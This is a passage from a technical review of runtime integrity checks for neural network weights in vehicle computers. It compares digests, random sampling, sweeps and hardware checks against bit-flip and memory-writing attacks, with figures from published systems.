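Only the second term shrinks with each round. With an 8-bit digest, one change in 256 is never detected, so 99% detection in the Apollo example takes 508 rounds (25 s) instead of 459. With a 2-bit digest, a quarter of such changes are never detected, so the verifier cannot reach 99%. With a 32-bit digest, the first term makes no practical difference.

A widespread change is less affected, because all the altered blocks would need matching digests to go undetected. With 100 tampered blocks and a 2-bit digest, 99% detection takes seven rounds instead of five.

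Some short digests detect small changes more reliably than this formula predicts. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses an 8-bit Pearson hash, which processes data one byte at a time through a scrambled table of 256 values. If only one byte changes, the final hash always changes too, because later steps never map two different intermediate values to the same one. The hash therefore detects every single bit flip. If two or more bytes change, the final hash can stay the same, as it did in about 0.4% of cases, or one in 256, in the paper's simulations. The paper's derivation shows that this figure is the chance of a miss, although the paper presents it as a lower limit on detection.

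If the digest key changed every round, a tampered block that matched by accident under one key would probably not match under the next. With a 2-bit digest, 99% detection of a single tampered block would then take 612 rounds, or 31 s. But the verifier would need reference values for every key, or a clean copy from which to compute them, and a longer digest usually requires fewer resources.

### Spot checks of stored files

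The best-known use of these formulas comes from cloud storage. A customer who stores a large archive with another company wants to check that the company still has it, without downloading it all. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposes a way to do this by sampling. Before uploading the file, the customer computes a tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. Later, the customer picks some blocks at random, and the storage company computes a short proof from those blocks and their tags. The customer can check the proof with a small key and doesn't need a copy of the file.

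The journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example in which the company has lost or corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks. Checking 460 random blocks detects this with more than 99% probability. An archive of ten billion blocks would need hardly any more checks if 1% were bad, because each random block would still have a 1% chance of being one of them.

The 460 blocks here and the 459 rounds for Apollo come from the same equation, 0.99ⁿ = 0.01, but each Apollo round takes far more work than checking one block of the archive. Because 1% of the archive's blocks are bad, each block the customer checks has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. In the car, only one block in 72,608 is bad, so the verifier has to read 726 blocks to get the same chance. A designer who applies the cloud storage figure of 460 blocks for 99% detection to a model would be assuming an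 attack on more than 700 blocks.

The assumption makes sense for storage, because a company that deletes customers' data to resell the space gains nothing unless it deletes a lot. Ateniese and colleagues say the method is unsatisfactory if the server corrupts only a few blocks. To fix this, they add an error-correcting code before the upload, as Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008) had proposed in *Robust Remote Data Checking*. The code can repair a small amount of damage, so an attacker has to destroy many blocks to cause a lasting loss, and sampling easily detects that. Secret permutations and encryption hide which blocks protect each other, so that the attacker can't concentrate the damage on one group. For reasonable settings, the combination reduced an attacker's chance of success from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

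This remedy only partly works for a running model. The owner of an archive can repair a block before using it, but a network uses the altered weight at its next inference, perhaps 50 ms later. Unless the hardware corrects weights every time it reads them, the redundancy helps the system recover after the alarm but doesn't shorten the time it runs on altered weights before then.

### Audits of how a model was trained

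*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which uses sampling to check a cloud company's work on a model. The customer pays the company to train the model further on the customer's data, known as fine-tuning, but never sees the weights. During training, the company records digests of the model's state at regular points and sends them to the customer. These points divide the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment reruns them and compares the results.

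Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. In the cases below, each block covers four layers and eight training steps, and the customer samples uniformly.

| What the company does | Blocks sampled | Chance of detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
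| Poisons a tenth of the training data | 20% | 35.9% |
| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipped training is the easiest to detect because it affects blocks throughout the record. Jin and colleagues found that replacing or altering the model at a single step is harder to catch. In the last row, the altered weights fit into one block, so k = 1 and the chance of detection equals the sampling rate. With two-layer blocks, the same change would span two blocks and the chance would rise to 74.9%. Smaller blocks help here because the change covers several layers, unlike a single flipped bit.

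In AFTUNE, the company has to send its digests before it learns which blocks the customer will check, so it cannot undo any cheating afterwards, as an attacker in a car might. Jin and colleagues also warn that if audits begin during training, the company may learn from their timing which blocks are likely to be checked next. They prefer to audit after training ends, but a runtime check has to happen during the drive.

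*SciCheck* (2026), another method for auditing training, compares the theory with measurements. Its verifier draws ten segments of a training run and repeats them. If a tenth of the run is fabricated, it should pass at most 35% of the time, and the measured pass rates for different models were between 31% and 49%. If half is fabricated, the theoretical maximum is 0.1%, and no such runs passed.

The 49% came from an image network, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the verifier did not draw any fabricated segment. Such a miss had an exact probability of 30% but occurred in 47% of runs. If the runs were independent, chance would produce an excess this large about once in 70 experiments, which is not alarming for the worst of several comparisons. But a faulty random number generator could also produce it. Engineers who rely on sampling in a vehicle should test the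 actual generator over many rounds and count how often it picks each block.

### Random samples and ordered sweeps

At 726 blocks per round, a sweep checks all of Apollo's blocks in about 100 rounds. If one block changes and stays changed, the sweep is certain to find it within about 5 s, and takes 2.5 s on average.

After 5 s, random sampling has read as much data as a sweep but still has a 37% chance of having missed the change, because independent rounds read some blocks several times before reading others once. After 100 rounds, the verifier has read about 63% of the blocks. A 99% chance of detection requires reading 1.4 GB, or 4.6 times the size of the model. At equal bandwidth, random sampling is therefore slower than a sweep at detecting a lasting change in one block, and a designer who worries only about random memory faults should choose a sweep.

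If 100 tampered blocks are scattered at random, a sweep needs five rounds for 99% detection, the same as random sampling. If they are next to each other, the sweep checks them all in a single round, so an attacker who alters them just after that round has almost the full 5 s before the sweep reaches them again. Random sampling reaches 99% detection in 0.25 s wherever the blocks are.

### Changes that do not last

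An attacker who can restore the weights can evade a predictable sweep by making a change and undoing it between two visits. In the Apollo example, almost 5 s pass between visits, so a well-timed change that lasts one second is never detected, however often the attacker repeats it.

With random sampling, an attacker cannot choose a time when a change is certain to go undetected. One second contains 20 rounds, so the verifier detects a change that lasts one second with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. This is a weak guarantee for one attack, but the probability of catching at least one change rises if the attacker keeps trying, and reaches 87% after ten such changes.

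To catch a single one-second change with 99% probability, the verifier would have to sample 21% of the blocks in each round, or 1.2 GB per second. A sweep that reads 5% of the blocks per round, or about 300 MB per second, completes a pass every second. It therefore reads every block during any change that lasts that long, even if the attacker knows the schedule. Random order helps only against changes shorter than one full pass, and if the hardware allows it, speeding up the sweep is a better defence than randomising it.

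### A new random order for each pass

The verifier can combine the two methods by shuffling all the blocks, reading each exactly once in the shuffled order, and then shuffling again. Detection time still has an upper limit of almost two passes, or 10 s for Apollo. The longest wait occurs when a block changes just after the verifier reads it at the start of one pass, and comes last in the next.

The table compares the three methods for one tampered block at the same reading speed. It assumes the attacker acts at a random moment unless otherwise noted.

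| Method | Average wait | 99% found within | Longest wait | Chance of catching a one-second change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sweep in a fixed order | 2.5 s | 5 s | 5 s | 20%, or 0% if the attacker times it |
| New random sample each round | 5 s | 23 s | no limit | 18% |
| New random order each pass | 2.9 s | 8 s | 10 s | 19–20% |

Shuffling is about as fast as the sweep on average and avoids its predictability, but the verifier must keep more information secret. An attacker who can find out which blocks the verifier has already read, perhaps by watching memory traffic, can alter those blocks without detection until the pass ends. With independent samples, knowing which blocks were read before doesn't help the attacker predict the next round, so the 18% still holds.

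Designers can combine the two methods by using half the reads for a shuffled pass and half for independent samples. The longest wait then doubles to about 20 s, but an attacker who can see every past read still has an almost 10% chance of being caught making a change that lasts one second.

The SMARM design already uses shuffled passes to check the program memory of small devices for malware that moves from block to block during the check. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, tested it on a microcontroller that was also running a real-time task. In the worst case they describe, the malware fits in one block and jumps to another after each reading. It escapes a whole pass about 37% of the time, because each of the n readings has a 1/n chance of hitting it and (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/e. Its chance of escaping seven passes is below 0.1%.

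An attacker can move an altered weight less freely, since its effect depends on its position in the network. But if there are many weights that are equally harmful to alter and the attacker can write to memory at will, the attacker can move the alteration in the same way. The two-pass limit then no longer applies, because it assumes that the change stays in one block.

Keeping the order secret also takes protected memory. Storing a complete shuffled list for Apollo's 72,608 blocks would need 17 bits per block, or 154 KB. One of Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon's variants stores only one bit per block to record which ones it has read, which would take 9 KB. But it has to search these bits for each new block, which lengthened a pass from 0.6 s to 9.3 s on their microcontroller with 8,192 small blocks. Their other variant computes each position by encryption and needs no list, but a pass took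 4.2 s. A car's computer is much faster and has more memory, so the complete list may be simplest there.

### Reading sensitive layers more often

Some weights affect a network's output more than others, so checking them all equally often seems wasteful. A verifier could instead give each block its own probability of being read. If block i has probability pᵢ, the verifier finds a lasting change in that block after 1/pᵢ rounds on average. The probabilities must add up to s, the number of blocks the verifier can read per round.

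In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar use an extreme form of this idea and check only the most sensitive layers. They estimate how much the network's error would grow if a weight changed sign, and rank the layers by their five most sensitive weights. On six image classifiers, checking one to five layers was enough to detect the attack in all 50 runs. For the network with the most layers, this meant checking five of 53.

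The attack in these tests selected the most damaging flips, whether or not they were in checked layers. Yet the paper's threat model allows the attacker to know which layers are checked. An attacker who uses that knowledge will alter an unchecked layer, where the probability of detection is zero. The experiments do not measure how much damage such an attack could do.

A less extreme weighting has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose Apollo's verifier spends half its reads on the most sensitive tenth of the blocks. It then reads each of those blocks with 5% probability per round and has a 99% chance of finding a single change there within 4.5 s. An informed attacker will instead change one of the remaining blocks, where the probability of a read falls to 0.56% per round and 99% detection takes 41 s, compared with 23 s under uniform sampling.

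If every block is equally useful to the attacker, uniform sampling is the verifier's best strategy. The probabilities pᵢ add up to s, so their average is s/N, which is f. The lowest probability cannot be higher than the average, and an attacker who knows the probabilities will choose the block with the lowest. The verifier therefore cannot guarantee more than f, and it can guarantee f only by reading all blocks with equal probability. Game theorists call this a minimax strategy because it minimises the harm from the attacker's best move. Jin and colleagues also advise uniform sampling when the customer wants to avoid revealing a preference for certain blocks.

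The best sampling probabilities change when some blocks can cause more harm than others. Let hᵢ be the harm that an altered block i causes per round. The expected harm before detection is then hᵢ/pᵢ, and the attacker will choose the block where this is largest. The verifier can minimize that maximum by reading each block with a probability proportional to the harm it could cause, which makes the ratio equal for all blocks. If one tenth of the blocks are ten times as harmful as the rest, the verifier should read them with a probability of 5.3% and the others with a probability of 0.53%. The most harm the attacker can expect to cause is then about a fifth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

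Sampling by estimated harm depends on the estimates being right. If an attacker discovers that corrupting a supposedly harmless block does as much damage as corrupting a sensitive one, the verifier will be reading that block only about half as often as under uniform sampling, so the expected harm is almost twice as large. This is some cause for concern because harmful weights were easy to hit in *GPUHammer*, which suggests that floating-point networks have them in many blocks.

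Weighted sampling is safer when the attacker cannot choose where to tamper. In AFTUNE, for example, poisoned data has to enter through the blocks that process the model's input. For the data-poisoning case in the table above, sampling 10% of those input blocks raises the chance of detection from 35.9% to 97.8%.

Random memory faults also occur regardless of how much harm they do, and *Aspis* protects the most important weights against them. If faults are equally likely in every block, expected harm is lowest when each block's reading probability is proportional to the square root of hᵢ. This weighting is milder than the one against an attacker, because a block that is ten times as harmful gets only about three times as many reads.

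A verifier that must handle both faults and attackers can reserve half its reads for uniform sampling and weight the rest by estimated harm. Every block then has a probability of at least f/2 of being read. Even if the harm estimates are wrong, detecting a single lasting change in Apollo with 99% probability takes at most 46 s, twice as long as with uniform sampling alone.

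## Measured cost of checking every weight at each inference

If a system can check all its weights before it acts on each output, it has little reason to sample. A full check detects a change to one block as easily as a change to thousands, and it raises the alarm before the altered weights can affect the car. Several teams have timed such synchronous checks on desktop computers, on an embedded board and in simulation. None of them sampled blocks at random or tested a check in a vehicle, so their results mainly provide a baseline that sampling has to improve on.

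### Hashing a whole network in 0.37 ms

*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) checks the weights of image classifiers that run on a GPU. Before deployment, the software computes a digest for each layer and stores the digests in memory with the weights. After the network classifies an image, the GPU hashes all the weights again, and the system releases the result only if every digest matches. After a mismatch, it can reload the correct weights.

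The team timed 8-bit networks on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card, one image at a time. The last three columns give the time each version of the check adds.

| Network | Weights in largest layer | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 36,864 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280,000 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
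| VGG-11 | 2,359,296 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

With SHA-256, VGG-11 takes almost nine times as long to produce a result. Plain xxHash doubles the time, but xxHash with a tree adds less than 2%. The paper reports an overhead of 0.10% for MobileNetV2 with the tree, which must be a mistake, because 0.19 ms is about 1% of 19.51 ms.

The tree helps because hashing is normally sequential. A hash function reads its input in small pieces, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so thousands of GPU threads can't share the work on one layer. Guo and colleagues therefore divide each layer into chunks and hash all the chunks at the same time. They then join the chunks' digests and hash those to get the layer's digest. Suppose a layer has n pieces and each step takes time t. Hashing it in one go takes (n − 1)t, while hashing it in c chunks takes

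(n/c − 1)t + (c − 1)t

The first term is the time for one chunk, and the second is the time for the joined digests. Using more chunks shortens the first but lengthens the second. The total time is smallest when n/c + c is smallest. Because n/c and c are positive and their product is always n, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best choice is c = √n, which takes 2(√n − 1)t.

With 64-byte pieces, for example, VGG-11's largest layer has 36,864 pieces. Hashing them in sequence takes 36,863 steps, but splitting them into 192 chunks of 192 pieces takes 191 + 191 = 382 steps, or 96 times fewer. The measured speed-up for the whole network was 60-fold. The formula assumes that the GPU can hash all the chunks at once and that each chunk's digest fills one piece. If the digests are shorter than a piece, as with xxHash, somewhat more than √n chunks would be best.

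The percentages would probably be higher in an optimised system, because faster inference software would make the same 0.37 ms a larger share of the total. VGG-11's largest layer is 64 times the size of ResNet-20's, yet its inference takes only 23% longer, which suggests that much of the inference time is fixed software overhead. Guo and colleagues do not give a time for SHA-256 with a tree. If the tree sped it up by the same factor of 60, a cryptographic check of VGG-11 would take about 2.7 ms.

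### Undoing the flips or forging the digest

This design uses an unkeyed hash, keeps the digests in ordinary memory and checks the weights only after inference. An attacker might therefore restore the weights before the check, or change the stored digest to match the altered weights. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker limited to Rowhammer can do neither, because each memory cell flips in only one direction and all the cells in a row flip the same way.

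The first half of the argument agrees with the *GPUHammer* experiments, in which every observed bit flipped in only one direction. But the attacker may have another way to restore the weights. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) attacked a desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. Their program filled the memory until the operating system dropped parts of the model, then made the system reload those parts from the model's file into cells that Rowhammer could flip. It could also pause the victim's program. Rowhammer doesn't change the file, so an attacker who repeated the reload after inference might restore the clean weights before the check. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and it might fail while the GPU is using that memory.

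To forge a digest, the attacker has to change the old value into the new one by flipping bits in only one direction. About half the bits of the old digest already have the value that flipping would produce, so the new digest must match all of those bits. For SHA-256, the paper puts the chance of such a match at 1 in 2¹²⁷, but the fast version of the check uses a 64-bit xxHash digest, and the same reasoning gives 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Since xxHash is public and fast, an attacker could try billions of harmful combinations of weight changes on another computer until one produces a digest that matches those bits.

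The attacker would then still have to flip about 16 specific bits within eight bytes of memory. On the most vulnerable card in *GPUThor*, only about one cell in 20,000 could be flipped. Forgery by Rowhammer alone therefore remains very unlikely, more because vulnerable cells are scarce than because each flips in only one direction.

None of this applies to an attacker who can write to memory, as in *GPUBreach*. That attacker can restore the weights after inference, or compute a new xxHash digest and store it. A secret key would stop the attacker from forging a digest, but not from restoring the weights. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) also argues that checking a language model's stored intermediate results for bit flips doesn't require a collision-resistant hash. That argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can write to memory either.

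### Two-bit digests for every group of weights

RADAR, the 2021 check by Li and colleagues, avoids a second read from memory by examining weights as the processor fetches them for inference. Its two-bit digest comes from M, the sum of a group of up to 512 weights after the secret key has reversed some of their signs:

S₁ = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2  S₂ = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes M by 128, so S₁ changes whenever an odd number of top bits flip. Depending partly on the secret signs, two flips can change M by 256, which changes S₂ but not S₁, or they can cancel and leave M unchanged.

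Li and colleagues also interleave the groups, so each group contains weights that are far apart in the layer. Harmful flips that are close together then usually fall into different groups, and the check detects each one separately. On ResNet-18, the check detected an average of 96.1% of the flipped bits in ten-flip attacks. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so the check would miss a whole attack far less than 3.9% of the time. In a smaller test, with ten random top-bit flips among 512 weights in groups of 32, it missed about one attack in 100,000.

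In a simulation of a processor with eight 1 GHz cores, the check lengthened ResNet-18's inference by 0.58% without interleaving and 1.83% with it. The figure of under 1% in the paper's summary excludes interleaving. For the smaller ResNet-20, the check added 5.27% with interleaving. A 13-bit CRC added almost 10% to ResNet-18's inference time and needed 36.4 KB for its reference values, compared with 5.6 KB for the two-bit digests. Inference took more than three seconds on the simulated processor, so these percentages may not hold on a computer that has to process an image every 50 ms.

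The main drawback is lower sensitivity to smaller changes. Flipping the second-highest bit of a weight changes M by 64, which alters the digest only about half the time, and flipping the lowest bit alters it less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and they propose a third digest bit for that case. This is reassuring for attacks that try to destroy accuracy, but a backdoor that needs only one flip may be a bigger problem, because the attacker might find a suitable bit below the top one.

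RADAR also has an unusually quick fallback, which sets every weight in a group to zero when that group fails the check. This does limited harm because most weights are already close to zero. After an attack that flipped ten bits, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128, compared with 69.8% before the attack. The network can keep running without a clean copy of its weights, though a car should probably rely on the network in this state only long enough to stop safely.

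### Checking only the most sensitive layers

HASHTAG, by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, saves time by hashing only the layers most sensitive to a weight changing sign. If a weight p becomes −p, it changes by 2p, so the network's error changes by roughly 2p multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the error responds to that weight. A single backward pass, as in training, gives the gradients for all the weights. HASHTAG multiplies each weight by its gradient and squares the result to get the weight's sensitivity, then scores each layer by averaging its five highest sensitivities.

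The team timed the check on a Jetson TX2, a small board for robots and similar devices. Hashing one to five layers took 0.1 to 1.8 ms, while inference on the board's GPU took 59 to 241 ms. The check added at most 0.8% to inference time. Each checked layer needs only 257 bytes of protected memory, 256 for the hash table and one for the digest.

The paper's statistical bound applies to attacks that change at least two weights in a checked layer. The hash misses one in 256 such changes, so if an attack makes them in l checked layers, the hash misses all of them with probability (1/256)ˡ, or one in 65,536 for two layers.

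Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that their check is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR when each check's running time is measured as a share of inference time. This comparison is misleading because their check covered seven of ResNet-18's 21 layers, while RADAR covered all of them, and because they used inference time on the board's CPU, which was 20.9 s. Their figure of 0.01% is therefore about 2 ms, or 1% of the 198.5 ms that inference took on the GPU.

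Extending HASHTAG to the whole network would protect the layers it now leaves unchecked, but would make it much slower, because each step of the hash needs the result of the previous one. Under the rough assumptions of five clock cycles per byte and a 2 GHz clock, one core would need 29 ms to hash ResNet-18's 11.6 MB of weights, or about 15% of the GPU's inference time.

### Cryptographic hashing of larger models

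On an ordinary processor, cryptographic hashing is still too slow for most real-time checks. Wang and colleagues timed a SHA-256 check as a possible defence against their own attack. It took 2.42 ms for ResNet-20, 111 ms for VGG-16 and 206 ms for ResNet-50, so they considered running it once, at deployment. The VGG-16 and ResNet-50 checks would each miss a 50 ms deadline, even without counting inference time.

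GPUs can hash weights much faster. Gan and Ghodsi extended the tree method to SHA-256, SHA-3 and BLAKE2. Each GPU thread hashes 8,192 bytes, and other threads then combine the digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Their largest test model was GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which they measured at 8.6 GB. Hashing it on a workstation processor took up to 26 s, depending on the hash function. The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor across the models and hash functions, and the highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. If the 26 s also refers to SHA-3, the GPU needed about 0.1 s. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, at most 30 times on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for it.

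A GPU often stores a model's layers in separate places, which complicates the check. Copying GPT2-XL into one continuous area before hashing doubled the memory it needed. Using a lookup table of layer locations, the threads could hash the weights in place with only 54 MB of extra memory. The in-place version was usually also the fastest.

These times come from checks at load time, when the GPU was not running inference. A check during operation would compete with the network for arithmetic units and memory bandwidth, and these measurements do not include the resulting slowdown.

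Spoczynski and Melara report that hashing on the GPU reduces the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also project that the fastest GPUs, which can read up to 3 TB/s, could verify a terabyte within seconds. This projection is a best case set by memory speed, and even at 3 TB/s, reading 100 GB takes 33 ms.

Memory speed is a particular problem for language models. When a typical model serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, because it needs almost all of them for every word or part of a word it produces. A separate check that reads all the weights again would roughly double the memory traffic and could halve the model's speed, even with a faster hash function.

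### Checking weights as they arrive

Hardware can avoid the second read by checking the same bytes that inference fetches. RADAR already did this in simulation with two-bit digests, and SILK, the 2026 design by Qi and colleagues, does it with a cryptographic key. A conventional chip would use bandwidth to fetch a separate keyed digest for every few hundred bytes, whereas SILK hides most of its check bits in the weights.

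The design divides a model with 4-bit weights into units of 512 weights. The lowest bits of the weights in each unit must together satisfy 36 secret equations. Many bit patterns satisfy them, so before deployment, software can choose one that changes the model's behaviour very little and then adjust later weights to compensate.

Writing a check into the weights changes the data it is meant to protect. Qi and colleagues solve this by including each unit's lowest bits in the equations for the next unit. The equations for unit 5, for example, depend on its own upper bits and the lowest bits of unit 4. The chip can therefore verify the units in order as they arrive. In the fastest setting, it starts calculating with a unit once that unit and the next one have passed. It releases results only after a 128-bit digest has confirmed the whole 8 KB segment. The chip locks a key after 64 failed checks,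 and the chance that altered weights enter the calculation before then is about one in a billion.

In a simulation of the chip's logic, reading all the weights of a language model with half a billion weights took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with the comparable design that uses separate digests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average.

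No one has manufactured the chip. The checking circuit and its memory take up about 25% as much area as the accelerator they protect. The 0.41% increase in time applies to a data rate of four bytes per clock cycle, which is only 2.4 GB/s at the 600 MHz that the team assumed for its area and power estimates. At four times that rate, the increase was 1.07%, but this assumes a faster cryptographic circuit that the team has not yet verified. SILK is also poorly suited to random sampling because the chip has to start at the beginning of a segment. Reading one random 512-byte item took 5.3 times as long as with separate digests.

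*SANAI* (2026) also embeds keyed bits in the weights but uses them to both detect and correct errors. The method kept accuracy close to normal with up to 12% of the bits flipped, and its checking circuit adds 0.41% in area.

Encrypting the weights does not replace these checks. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a circuit that decrypts weights on their way from shared memory to the accelerator. The circuit combines the incoming data with a stream of secret bits derived from the memory address, which it can compute while waiting for the data. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a more recent board than the TX2, computing the bits took 12.1 ns and a memory access took 38.7 ns. From such measurements, Naskar projects that decryption would leave 98.4% of the memory bandwidth available.

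If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted weights, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights and the circuit doesn't detect the change. Naskar calls this gap security-critical and leaves keyed digests and a hash tree to future work. Adding them would probably cause more delay than the decryption does, since a circuit can't compute a digest until the data arrives.

### Which models leave time for a full check

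A full check is possible only if the verifier can hash the whole model in the time left after inference. In the earlier example of a camera that delivers an image every 50 ms, inference took 35 ms and left 15 ms. The table shows the largest model the verifier could check in those 15 ms at each hash speed, if nothing else used the same processor or memory. The first two speeds come from the xxHash project's desktop measurements, and the third is an estimate from the GPT2-XL result.

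| Method | Speed | Largest model in 15 ms |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLAKE2 on one desktop core | 1.1 GB/s | 16.5 MB |
| xxHash on one desktop core, at memory speed | 28 GB/s | 420 MB |
| SHA-3 tree on a workstation GPU (Gan and Ghodsi) | about 90 GB/s | about 1.3 GB |

Sampling is hard to justify for most camera networks if the only concern is random faults, or attackers who can flip bits but can't reach the verifier or reload clean weights. A desktop core could check all 297 MB of Apollo's weights with xxHash in 10.6 ms, and a GPU tree would probably take less time. Random sampling would take up to 23 s to find a single tampered block in Apollo with 99% probability, while the full check would find it before the next output.

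If an attacker can write to memory, the system needs a cryptographic or keyed digest and an isolated verifier. The verifier often runs on the main processor and can't use the GPU unless the GPU is isolated too. At BLAKE2's speed, it could check openpilot's 5.8 million convolution weights in 5.3 ms if they were 8-bit integers. At 32 bits each, openpilot's weights would take 21 ms, which is too long, and Apollo's would take 270 ms. Sampling is useful in these cases and on car computers that are much slower than a desktop.

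For models of several gigabytes, limited memory bandwidth can make a separate check of every weight too slow, whichever hash is used. The remaining options are to check weights in hardware as they arrive from memory, which would require new chips in existing car computers, or to check only part of the model at a time.

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of check. For Apollo, the desktop core could run xxHash over all the weights in 10.6 ms and then compute keyed BLAKE2 digests for a random 1% of the blocks in another 2.7 ms, which fits within the available 15 ms. The xxHash check would catch bit flips before the car acts on them, and the BLAKE2 check would eventually catch a lasting change by an attacker who had also replaced the xxHash digests.

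## Measured cost of checks that run alongside inference

Inference does not wait for an asynchronous check, so the main overhead is the processor time and memory bandwidth that the check takes from other work. Most of the measurements come from two research prototypes that check asynchronously. SAVE compares all of a model's weights with a clean copy, while AttestLLM examines a random sample of a language model's layers. Neither team tested its system on a vehicle.

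### One layer behind the network

A GPU can compute and move data at the same time because a separate circuit, the copy engine, moves the data. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to take the check off the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long inference takes. When the GPU finishes a layer, the copy engine sends that layer's weights to main memory. The CPU compares them with a clean copy while the GPU computes the next layer. The table shows the sequence for a hypothetical network in which each layer takes 2 ms to compute, and its weights take 1 ms to copy and 1 ms to compare.

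| Time | GPU | Copy engine | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | computes layer 1 | idle | idle |
| 2–3 ms | starts layer 2 | copies layer 1's weights | idle |
| 3–4 ms | finishes layer 2 | idle | compares layer 1's weights |
| 4–5 ms | starts layer 3 | copies layer 2's weights | idle |

The CPU finds an altered weight in layer 1 within 2 ms of the end of that layer's calculation, and SAVE then repeats the calculation from there. The last layer's weights reach the CPU only after the network has produced its output, so a designer has to decide whether to hold the output until they arrive. This delay can be short, since ResNet-50's last layer has about two million weights, or 8 MB at 32 bits each. An RTX 4090 graphics card transfers data to its host computer over PCIe at up to about 32 GB/s, so copying this layer takes roughly 0.3 ms.

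Waiting for that last comparison would make the check synchronous, but the GPU could still run all the layers without pausing. Qi and colleagues' simulated chip also holds back results, and it stops doing arithmetic if the output buffer fills.

The copying also has to keep up with inference. At 32 GB/s, a 100 MB model takes 3 ms to copy, but a 14 GB language model takes over 0.4 s. If the GPU computes layers faster than they can be copied, unchecked layers accumulate and detection takes longer.

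### What the 8% covers

Zheng and colleagues tested SAVE on image classifiers and on models that choose actions for robots and other agents. SAVE increased latency by 8% on average on an RTX 4090 and a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. At that rate, a 35 ms inference would take about 38 ms and still meet a 50 ms deadline. The latency increase was 10% to 15% for an image classifier that used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

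These figures cover much more than the weight check, because SAVE also protects the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. It keeps the most vulnerable of these in 6 MB of GPU memory assumed to be free of bit flips. It checks whether others fall within the range their layer can produce, and recomputes some on the CPU with low-precision integers. The weights stay in ordinary GPU memory because the CPU has a clean copy to compare them with.

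In a separate test, asynchronous verification added only 0.05% to computing time, so the weight check probably causes little of the 8%. But SAVE used 20% more CPU time than the unprotected model and needed enough main memory for a second copy of the weights. In a car, the extra CPU time may have to come from planning or control.

The team also simulated flips of up to 4,096 consecutive bits. ResNet-50 and a decision-making model kept their accuracy with SAVE, but without protection accuracy fell below 5% after three flips. This is good evidence for comparing all the weights but not for sampling them, because 4,096 bits take up only 512 bytes and usually fit into one 4 KB block. A verifier that reads 1% of the blocks would have about a 1% chance per round of finding the flips.

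SAVE protects against random faults. Zheng and colleagues ignore the case in which a bit flips before the GPU uses it and flips back before the CPU checks it, because the interval is so short. This is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker who can write to GPU memory could change a weight and restore it before the check. SAVE also runs as ordinary software, so an attacker who controls the operating system could switch it off.

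### When the clean copy shares the same memory

Zheng and colleagues assume that other measures protect the clean copy in the CPU's memory. On a desktop computer, the CPU and the graphics card have separate memory chips, which makes the copy easier to protect. A Jetson Orin has one memory for both, as *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) shows in a comparison of such devices. There, the clean copy is stored in the same kind of memory cells as the weights and is vulnerable to the same faults.

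A random fault is unlikely to damage the same weight in both copies, so comparing them will still detect the fault, but it won't identify the damaged copy. If the fault is in the clean copy, a repair would write the damage into a working model. Engineers can avoid this by storing a digest for each block of the clean copy and checking the block against it before any repair.

Sharing one memory also means that copying uses more of its bandwidth. The system reads and writes each weight to copy it, then reads both versions to compare them, so every byte of the model crosses the memory bus four times unless caches absorb some of this traffic. The table applies this to Apollo's 297 MB of weights, with one round every 50 ms. Zhang and Ma give the Orin's memory bandwidth as 205 GB/s.

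| Method | Memory traffic | Share of the Orin's bandwidth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy and compare all weights | 24 GB/s | 12% |
| Hash all weights in place | 5.9 GB/s | 3% |
| Hash a random 1% in place | 0.06 GB/s | 0.03% |

Hashing in place needs a quarter of the traffic, and sampling reduces it by another factor of 100. The first method could noticeably slow a network that already uses most of the bandwidth, but sampling would hardly affect it. These figures are calculated, and nobody seems to have measured all three methods on one device.

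Separate memory still leaves possible contention for the PCIe connection, which Zheng and colleagues treat as free during inference. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) describes servers in which several GPUs share one connection, so a guarantee for n GPUs has to assume that each gets only 1/n of the bandwidth. A car computer with two accelerators on one connection would have the same problem.

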